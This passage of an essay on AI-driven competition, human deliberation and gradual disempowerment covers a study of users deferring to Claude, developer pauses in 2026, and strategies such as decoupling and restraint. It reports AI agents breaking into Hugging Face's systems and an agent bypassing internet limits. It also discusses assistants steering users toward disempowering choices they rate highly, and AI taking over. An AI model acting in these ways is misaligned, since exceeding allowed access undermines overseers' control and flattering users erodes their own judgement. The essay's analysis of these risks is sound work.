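These reasons are less reassuring if AI replaces the employees. A company would then need only its shareholders, and a bureaucracy staffed by AI might defend itself very well. Christiano worried less about institutions than about AI alignment, and hoped the same principles would help with both. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, each AI may do exactly what its institution asks while the institution drifts away from what people want.

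### Would the owners notice?

Shareholders and heads of government would still be human. In a reply to the paper, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds it hard to see how they could lose power if their AI is aligned. They could ask it whether they were losing control and tell it to prevent that. There would also be relatively few of them, since a small number of countries and companies lead in AI.

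Davidson accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose labour has no economic value. He expects this to concentrate power among capital owners, executives and officials, and sees little reason to think all humans would lose power. If he is right, human deliberation might stay in control, but most humans would have no part in it.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that people at the top face competition too. A chief executive who fully understands the danger and brings back human oversight may still lose her market to a rival. Ownership may not protect her either. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were very rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows power passing from one human group to another, as Davidson expects.

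Some defenders of the argument point to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. A future president might similarly sign whatever AI advisers put in front of him. Critics reply that the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a series of open struggles than a gradual decline that nobody noticed. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II was driven from the throne.

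The defenders have a better answer when they point to culture. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it may change what the owners of AI want. An owner may come to believe, for example, that AI should run her company. This is the problem of persuasion again, except that no particular rival has to do the persuading.

The loss would be smaller if some people kept control of their AI. If people with 1% of humanity's resources did so and could match everyone else's strategies, human influence might fall a hundredfold without disappearing. But Taylor's theorems guarantee a share only to majorities, so they would not cover a group that small.

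### People who let a chatbot decide

Some people already let AI make personal and moral decisions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

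The researchers rated three kinds of potential harm. The AI might distort what a user believes about the world, for example by confirming a delusion that the government is following him. A user might rely on it for moral judgements, such as whether he is a good person. Or he might let it make important personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

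| What the AI may distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Decisions and actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. If people have 100 million conversations with AI a day, a rate of 0.018% means 18,000 a day in which someone shows signs of having acted against their own values on an AI's advice. The true rate may be higher, because many people who regret such a decision never tell the AI.

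The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. People who relied on the AI's moral judgement nearly always asked for it, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. The AI often told them that a partner was "toxic" or that they should leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship.

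The ratings are imprecise. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that still allows a "mild" case to count as "moderate". Deferring to someone else is also often reasonable, as when a patient takes a doctor's advice. The study didn't compare AI users with people who asked a friend or consulted a horoscope, so it can't show that AI made anyone more dependent than they would otherwise have been. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic.

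None of these users was competing with a rival who had handed more decisions to AI. But the companies that make the assistants do compete, and users tended to like the conversations that put their judgement at risk. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user were rated positively more often than usual. They also tested an AI model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. A developer that trains its AI to please users may therefore encourage them to stop deciding for themselves. The proportion of rated conversations with such potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

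Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could affect competition between workers. People will probably have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI that works alone. If those who accept whatever the AI writes get more done, their work will spread, even when it expresses values that no one has thought about.

### AI developers in 2026

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Developers could interrupt that progress, and they know more than most people about the risks, so their behaviour is a useful test of whether anyone will give up a competitive advantage to keep control.

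In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise to keep human judgement in charge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the prediction that competition makes firms less cautious, though Anthropic could still choose to pause.

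Several pauses followed that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

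Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver must slow down and none may overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Any of them could still overtake. When OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, Anthropic launched a model the same day.

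These pauses are weak evidence that developers will give up an advantage for the sake of control. OpenAI paused after incidents that could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits, so pausing may have been in its commercial interest anyway.

### Calls to slow down together

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole industry. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

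Amodei's rivals replied more warmly than a simple model of competition would predict. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry did not need to slow down, though he said his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Altman and Musk gave up very little by agreeing with the essay, and even the promise about evaluators did not require OpenAI to train its models more slowly.

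The US government was less consistent. In August, Siegler described a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before companies released them widely. In September, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

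### A six-week delay

Anthropic did more on its own in November by putting off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before pretraining began.

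This is better evidence than the summer pauses because no incident forced the company to act. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, the delay could use up about half its lead. He says Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones, and the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

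AI can also increase the progress lost with each week of waiting. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a study by METR, which evaluates AI, that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a complete halt of six weeks would lose almost as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have without AI. But smaller research projects continued during Anthropic's pause and made up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

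Anthropic also gave up some of its capacity to compete. It moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It made these changes soon after its initial public offering, which raised $81.3 billion from investors who presumably wanted it to grow.

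However, Anthropic's delay was for fixing vulnerabilities, not for deciding what AI should be used for. Engineers can tell when they have fixed a vulnerability, and Amodei could give investors a provisional date, though he said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. People working out what they value can't promise to finish by January and might need decades. A company that can withstand a delay of six weeks may not be able to withstand one of a year.

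Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In the November essay, he argued that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed that companies assess risks before each new round of training and each release, that government agencies or licensed independent organisations test their models, and that a regulator be able to ban the release of a dangerous one. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become.

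### A delay with every new model

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period that could matter more in the long run than the six-week delay. After finishing a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build the next ones. The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. He said Anthropic might lengthen the period over time.

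The six-week delay happens once, but the waiting period returns with every model, so it can open a growth gap. Suppose a company would otherwise finish a new model every 90 days and can do nothing useful while it waits. With a 14-day wait, it would finish one every 104 days, about 13% more slowly than a rival that doesn't wait. With a 60-day wait, it would be 40% slower. If it followed Amodei's advice and waited 90 days, it would finish one new model for every two that its rival finished. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because engineers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

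## What can be done if protected deliberation cannot keep pace?

A company that waits months after every new model falls further behind with each one, and people who want decades to settle their values could fall much further behind. If they can't match their rivals' growth, they can try to hold those rivals back, or accept less influence and hope to use it better.

### Restraining rivals instead of matching them

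In Christiano's argument, the majority copies the minority, but he notes that a majority can often just stop a minority from doing harm. People don't need to burn galaxies or run suffering minds themselves if they can prevent a rival from doing so. Restraining rivals therefore helps most where copying them would be worst, such as when they maximise power or gamble with everyone's survival.

Stopping rivals requires a majority that agrees on whom to stop and can find them. One critic of the strategy-stealing argument thought humanity should meet a rogue AI with overwhelming force, but said the AI would probably hide from the people who control the other 99% of the world's resources.

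The majority must also act while it is still much stronger. Suppose stopping a rival takes ten times the rival's resources. A majority that starts with 99 times as much and grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly will fall below that tenfold advantage after about 46 years. If the gap is 50 points, this will happen in less than five years. People may therefore have to decide what to forbid long before they have finished deliberating.

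Carlsmith says restraint could mean banning the creation of AI with power-maximising values, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. He compares this to Cronus in Greek myth, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Some of these controls may be necessary anyway, for instance to stop people from spreading instructions for making a weapon that could destroy everything.

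Any ban on power-maximisers has to define what counts as one, but a member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that the first ones will probably be halfway cases. Carlsmith replied that the same reasons for restraint apply to every degree of power-maximising. Enforcers would then have to watch for gradual changes in values, including in their own.

The majority may also be wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) warns that a majority could ban goods it doesn't much care about, even if minorities value them highly, and compares this to today's nearly universal bans on most recreational drugs. The majority might similarly suppress an important discovery that a minority made by deliberating well.

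### Pausing the competition

In 2021, Christiano discussed the alternatives using the example of two competitors, Alice and Bob, who have not yet worked out what they want. They could agree to stop competing until they have. Neither would then fall behind by thinking slowly or waste resources on competing.

Christiano considers this hard to achieve, because Alice and Bob would have to stop not only fighting but also any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. Even a small violation would compound. If a party with 1% of the world's resources secretly grew them by 5% a year while everyone else stood still, it would own about a tenth of the total after fifty years. The AI developers' pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks and stopped only some of their work.

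A pause would also change the balance of power, since it could make AI or weapons less valuable to those who are ahead in them, and they would have reason to resist it. A pause wouldn't stop persuasion either. If Alice could no longer gain by building factories, she could still gain by changing Bob's mind.

People might pause only the steps that are hardest to reverse, such as settling space. A commenter told Christiano that if biological humans do the deliberating, space settlement would probably have to wait until they finish. Christiano agreed that their deliberation is slow. He expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, but he didn't know whether a pause would last long enough. He had imagined people deliberating for ten years or perhaps a generation, and conceded that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he didn't think very likely, was that people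 would quickly reach agreements to protect slower deliberators from a huge competitive loss, then finish deliberating at different times over years or decades.

### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Because a full pause is so uncertain, Christiano proposed decoupling as a stopgap. Alice and Bob keep competing but try to keep the competition from affecting their conclusions. Pausing is the special case in which they finish deliberating before they compete.

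He worries that competition pushes people to become good at winning fights, to rely on whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideas spread best. Deliberation should instead let them become the people they want to be and adopt views they really believe. Without AI, Alice and Bob can only compete now and plan to deliberate later, after years of competing have changed them.

With aligned AI, each person can hand over the contest to an AI. For example, Alice's AI makes money, fights if necessary and keeps her safe, while she talks, learns and thinks. When she has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gained. Eventually, her own efforts would add so little to her AI's that she could ignore the contest.

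Decoupling deliberation from competition removes the delay of waiting for people to choose final goals. It requires AI that is aligned, good at gaining flexible influence and able to shield its users from the effects of competition. If AI isn't aligned, deliberation and competition become more tightly connected than before. People can then compete only by empowering AI that seeks influence for itself, and they end up competing with their own AI too. In the worst case, whatever values the most capable AI systems tend to have will shape the future. Christiano thinks the answer to "What should we do when we disagree?" should not depend on which AI design is best at making money.

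Christiano imagines people in this arrangement living fairly familiar lives. They might cure diseases and end hunger early on, but change themselves slowly, even if technology could quickly make them much smarter. The kinds of moral change people know and trust come from thinking and talking, gradually adjusting their norms and raising new generations. He would postpone even a move to predicted deliberation until everybody was ready, which could be many years after it became possible.

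### Where decoupling breaks down

Christiano doesn't fully expect people to be able to separate deliberation from competition. For example, Alice needs to talk with Bob, because he knows things she doesn't and they have to settle their differences. But if each fears being manipulated by the other, both have a reason to get smarter first. That starts a new race, and Alice may hand her thinking to an AI she doesn't trust in order to keep up.

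Alice's instructions may also fail to cover some situations. One commenter argued that in a strange enough situation, she may not know what she wants her AI to do, and the AI may be unable to infer it. She would then have to deliberate about the competition she was trying to ignore. Competitors would have an incentive to surprise her with such situations by acting in ways she has never considered. The commenter expected people to feel overwhelmed quickly unless something limited the competition.

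A different problem, raised by Wei Dai, is that people may lose much of their motive to think if AI does the competing for them. Much thinking and arguing helps people show that they are clever or loyal, which can win them careers, allies and partners. Nobody knows how well people would deliberate without that motive.

Some people would lose by decoupling and might oppose it. People who can afford a lot of advertising would have less use for their money if others were shielded from ads. Others want something from Earth to spread through the universe, and unprotected competition already pushes in that direction. Decoupling also wouldn't help against a rival that gains speed by burning galaxies, because the deliberating side's disadvantage would come from its own values.

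### Does deliberation need competition?

Even if decoupling worked perfectly, Christiano finds one consequence frightening. People would keep their resources no matter how badly they deliberated. He gives three examples:

- Alice doesn't care what happens with her resources and never wants to think seriously about it.
- Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do.
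- Charlie is careless, and over a long enough time he will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad.

Normally, all three would lose influence to people who were more careful or had more accurate beliefs. If everyone's share were safe, they could spend huge resources on projects that nobody really likes.

Dai thinks people may have learned to deliberate well only because competition forced them to. In his account, the habits of reasoning from the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without competitive pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people partly choose beliefs to signal who they are. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good habits, as Dai thinks cable news and social media have done.

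Dai and Christiano disagree about how much is at stake. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would lose well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest people alive today could avoid would lose about 10%, and that harder ones would lose another 10%. Competition might prevent half of the first kind and few of the second, so on his figures it would save roughly 5% of the potential value. Giving that up would be a large loss, but much smaller than what people might lose if competition determined their values.

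Neither Dai nor Christiano has strong evidence for his view. Dai pointed to public debate, which he thought had recently become much worse, but he acknowledged that nobody can observe permanent decline in the distant future. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline would be widespread. He also thought that many of the ways a society could decline depend on violence and insecure property, so a peaceful, prosperous society would be less vulnerable.

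People could try to keep some of the discipline that competition imposes without its dangers. Christiano suggests that careful deliberators look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then ask whether they still endorse those choices. Countries could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. He estimates that most of the avoidable loss comes from people permanently committing to a poor view, so he would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, perhaps until people show they are competent to make them.

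### Deliberating apart

Rival groups could separate, perhaps for a very long time, to avoid manipulating each other. They could still trade, but they couldn't genuinely learn from each other. Separation reduces the danger from persuasion and removes one reason to race, but each group must be able to protect itself and have enough internal variety to correct its own mistakes.

The two parties may find it difficult to come back together. While they are apart, either may decide to treat the other as an opponent, and the other can't easily tell. Christiano suggests that they could share details of their histories, or that each could join a new community built for the purpose, whose origins both trust, though he calls such approaches exotic.

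They may also have less in common by then. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot will be close together after ten metres, but perhaps not after a hundred miles. Groups that consult differently trained AI advisers, or redesign their own minds, could diverge much faster.

Alice and Bob could stay in contact if they agreed not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. A larger society could adopt such rules, or divide into communities with their own rules. Somebody would first have to define manipulation and find a way to enforce the rules. Dai said a sane civilisation would have many people working on this, but as far as he could tell, almost nobody was.

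### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

If competition speeds up while Alice and Bob talk, one of them may become vastly more powerful before they reach an agreement. Early on, when neither knew who would win, both might have promised to treat each other with respect. Once the outcome is clear, the winner has much less reason to make that promise.

Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of ending up with 99% of the resources while the other gets 1%. If the value of resources grows with their square root, agreeing beforehand to split them equally guarantees each rival 0.71 of the maximum value. Without an agreement, each gets 0.55 on average. After the contest, however, the winner has 0.99 and would lose by sharing. If value grows in direct proportion to resources, each rival averages 0.5 with or without an agreement, so agreeing to share benefits them only if they dislike risk.

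Forethought gives a related reason to bargain early. People who aren't yet rich mostly want things that moderate wealth can provide. Once they have those things, their remaining wants may grow with their wealth, so that they want, for example, ever more galaxies. A deal that would satisfy them today might then seem far too small.

But a quick agreement could commit people to something they haven't thought through. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of dividing up space. If whoever arrives first may keep a star system, a few people might control almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade, many resources go to people who will squander them. Some moral views would regard any such division as a catastrophe.

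Christiano thinks it would be hard for people to understand the situation well enough to divide space directly, so they might instead agree on a process for deciding later. Two rivals could promise to avoid learning who is winning until they reach a fuller agreement. They could also promise to divide everything later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who was winning. Christiano calls these ideas weird, and they work only if the eventual winner keeps the promise. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break. Such contracts would secure early promises but also make it easier for people to bind themselves to mistakes.

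### Winning the race in order to end it

Dai suggested in the comments on Christiano's essay that somebody could instead gain a large enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI. The winner could then remove almost every disadvantage that comes from having rivals, including power-maximisers who would never agree to a pause.

To get there, the actor must first outcompete everyone. Suppose it needs ten times the resources of its strongest rival. If the two start level and the actor grows 20 percentage points a year faster, reaching that lead would take more than 11 years, during which it could hardly slow down to deliberate. Its rivals would also have reason to join forces against it, as Millidge pointed out about any AI that starts to take over.

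Even winning might not help deliberation, because after years of racing the people in charge might no longer want to stop and think. Forethought doubts that a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and then pursuing it, though a surprising number of people who read its drafts expected this. Its reason is that powerful people may not want an open-ended inquiry into their own values. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and a dictator could choose AI advisers in the same way.

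Concentrating power also reduces the number of moral views with any influence. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right view after reflection. If ten people chosen at random held all the power, the chance that at least one of them would reach it would be about 1%. With 5,000 people, the chance would be over 99%. People who seize power are not a random sample, so the chance for a small group could be higher or lower.

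### The dangers of central control

Anyone who restrains all serious rivals must be able to watch and overpower them, and could use that power against the people it was meant to protect. *How to make the future better* argues that superintelligence already tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon becomes worthless and those who can spend the most on computing have the greatest cognitive abilities. A system for restraining rivals would concentrate power further.

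Even a world government that is at first secure for only a short time could become permanent. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty. If each period were twice as long as the last, ten periods would add up to more than 10,000 years.

Carlsmith lists other ways central control could go wrong. People support it because they imagine their favourite version, but they may get an incompetent or totalitarian one. Those in charge could behave like a guild or monopoly that keeps newcomers out. Experiment and discovery could stop, depriving deliberation of much of what it needs. He also thinks restraining competition takes extraordinary foresight, because competition goes on at many levels at once, including inside any organisation trying to prevent it.

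A post on Robin Hanson's blog, *the past and future of good and evil*, argues that our culture's values are changing fast, and for the worse, so a world government that acts in their name would seem bad. This challenges people who want to control competition, who often say they are protecting stable, shared human values. The objection is stronger against a government that enforces today's morality than against one that only keeps the question of values open, although the latter must still decide which rivals threaten that openness.

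Leaving everyone free to compete is dangerous too. One commenter on LessWrong worried that philosophical progress might be derailed more easily in a decentralised, competitive world. Carlsmith proposed restraining at least power-maximisers. When someone observed that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he largely agreed. He thought the true answer might be boring, and that people needed the right mix of central control and freedom.

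### Accepting a smaller share

People can deliberate without stopping anyone if they are willing to end up with less. They then need to compare the influence they lose with what they gain by using the rest better. Let $s_D$ be their final share of resources if they deliberate and $s_N$ their share if they don't. Let $v_D$ and $v_N$ be the value they get from each unit of resources in the two cases, on a scale where the best possible use scores 1. Deliberation pays if:

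$$s_D \, v_D > s_N \, v_N$$

If deliberation raises the value of each unit of resources from 0.3 to 0.9, it is worthwhile as long as people keep more than a third of the share they would otherwise have had. With a growth gap of 5 percentage points a year, an actor that starts with 1% of the world's resources reaches that limit after about 22 years, and one that starts with 99% reaches it after about 106 years.

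The figures of 0.3 and 0.9 are only illustrative, and both may be too high. According to Forethought, MacAskill now expects a future in which humanity survives to achieve only 5% to 10% of its potential value. The rule should also be applied to the expected value of deliberation, which includes the chance that it fails. If deliberation is equally likely to raise the value to 0.9 or leave it at 0.3, its expected value is 0.6, and people must keep half of their share. If Dai is right that people deliberate badly without competition, they must keep more of it.

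The share people need to keep also depends on what rivals do with the rest. The rule assumes that rivals' resources produce nothing of value. If each unit in their hands is worth 0.2, people need to keep only a seventh of their share, because losing resources does less harm. If rivals cause suffering and each unit is worth −0.3, people need to keep half.

A small share is useful only if people can keep it. If rivals always grow faster, the share will eventually shrink to almost nothing, and a stronger rival may take it. Hanson compared a world run by robots to a country where one might retire. Retired people mostly need neighbours who respect their property, and robots that settle their own disputes under the same laws that protect people's property would have a reason to keep those laws in force.

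### When value does not grow with resources

The rule assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that, on this view, a wonderful civilisation that fills the Milky Way achieves only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because people could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

On other views, value has an upper limit that people could approach with far fewer resources. Suppose resources beyond 1% of the total add nothing. An actor whose share falls from 50% to 2% because it deliberates still has more than it needs, so it does three times as well by deliberating. Under the rule, however, it should not deliberate, because it keeps only a twenty-fifth of its share.

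Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible views are so undemanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and there are many other civilisations, human beings add so little to the total that the value they add is still roughly proportional to the resources they use. If good and bad things instead count separately, with a limit on how much the good can add, a small share might secure most of the available good. But a little suffering elsewhere could outweigh it, so people would have to care a great deal about what their rivals did. Proportional value is therefore a reasonable default for the calculation.

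Trade can help a party with a small share get more of what it wants if the parties want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, most people would be content with a pleasant, ordinary society, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Two groups that each want every galaxy for different purposes have much less to offer each other. Threats could turn bargaining into extortion, and Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice.

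### Fixing values now

Finally, people could stop deliberating and give their AI a permanent goal. The AI would no longer have to wait for their decisions, and a rival could no longer redirect it by changing their minds. Any disadvantage that comes from their values would remain.

By the rule above, fixing values now is better if deliberation would cost more than two thirds of their share in the first example. People don't have to make this decision all at once, however. If $s$ is their current share and $\Delta v / v$ is the proportional improvement they expect from one more year of thought, another year pays roughly when:

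$$\frac{\Delta v}{v} > \text{growth gap} \times (1 - s)$$

With a gap of 5 percentage points, a group with 1% of the resources needs to expect an improvement of about 5% from the coming year to justify deliberating for that year. A group with 99% needs only 0.05%, so a large majority has reason to continue even when progress is very slow. A small group might reasonably stop, although it could miss an important insight that takes decades to reach.

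The improvement matters only if people act on what they learn. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys her partner a birthday present even though she may suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, she would think the money should go elsewhere. People who know they would ignore unwelcome conclusions gain less by deliberating. They still risk a great deal by making their present values permanent, because they could not act on those conclusions later if they became willing to.

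### Matching options to disadvantages

The table shows which options help with each disadvantage and what people would still have to deal with.

| Disadvantage | Options that address it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI waits for people to choose final goals | Decoupling; pausing; fixing values now | Urgent decisions under decoupling; permanent mistakes after fixing values |
| Rivals grow faster | Pausing; restraint; a decisive lead; accepting a smaller share | Secret growth; a share that keeps shrinking |
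| Rivals settle space first | A pause on settlement; early agreements; restraint | Cheating; an unwise division of space |
| Manipulation and asymmetric persuasion | Deliberating apart; rules against manipulation; fixing values now | Less learning; difficulty in reuniting |
| Threats to people or to what they value | Restraint; a decisive lead | Weak actors with very destructive technology |
| Negative-sum races | Pausing; early agreements | Verification and enforcement |
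| Power-maximising or reckless rivals | Restraint; a decisive lead | Hidden rivals; abuse of central control |
| Moral limits on how people compete | Restraint; accepting a smaller share | Less influence for scrupulous actors |
| Careless or deluded deliberation | Safe forms of competition; limits on binding commitments | Errors that nobody recognises |
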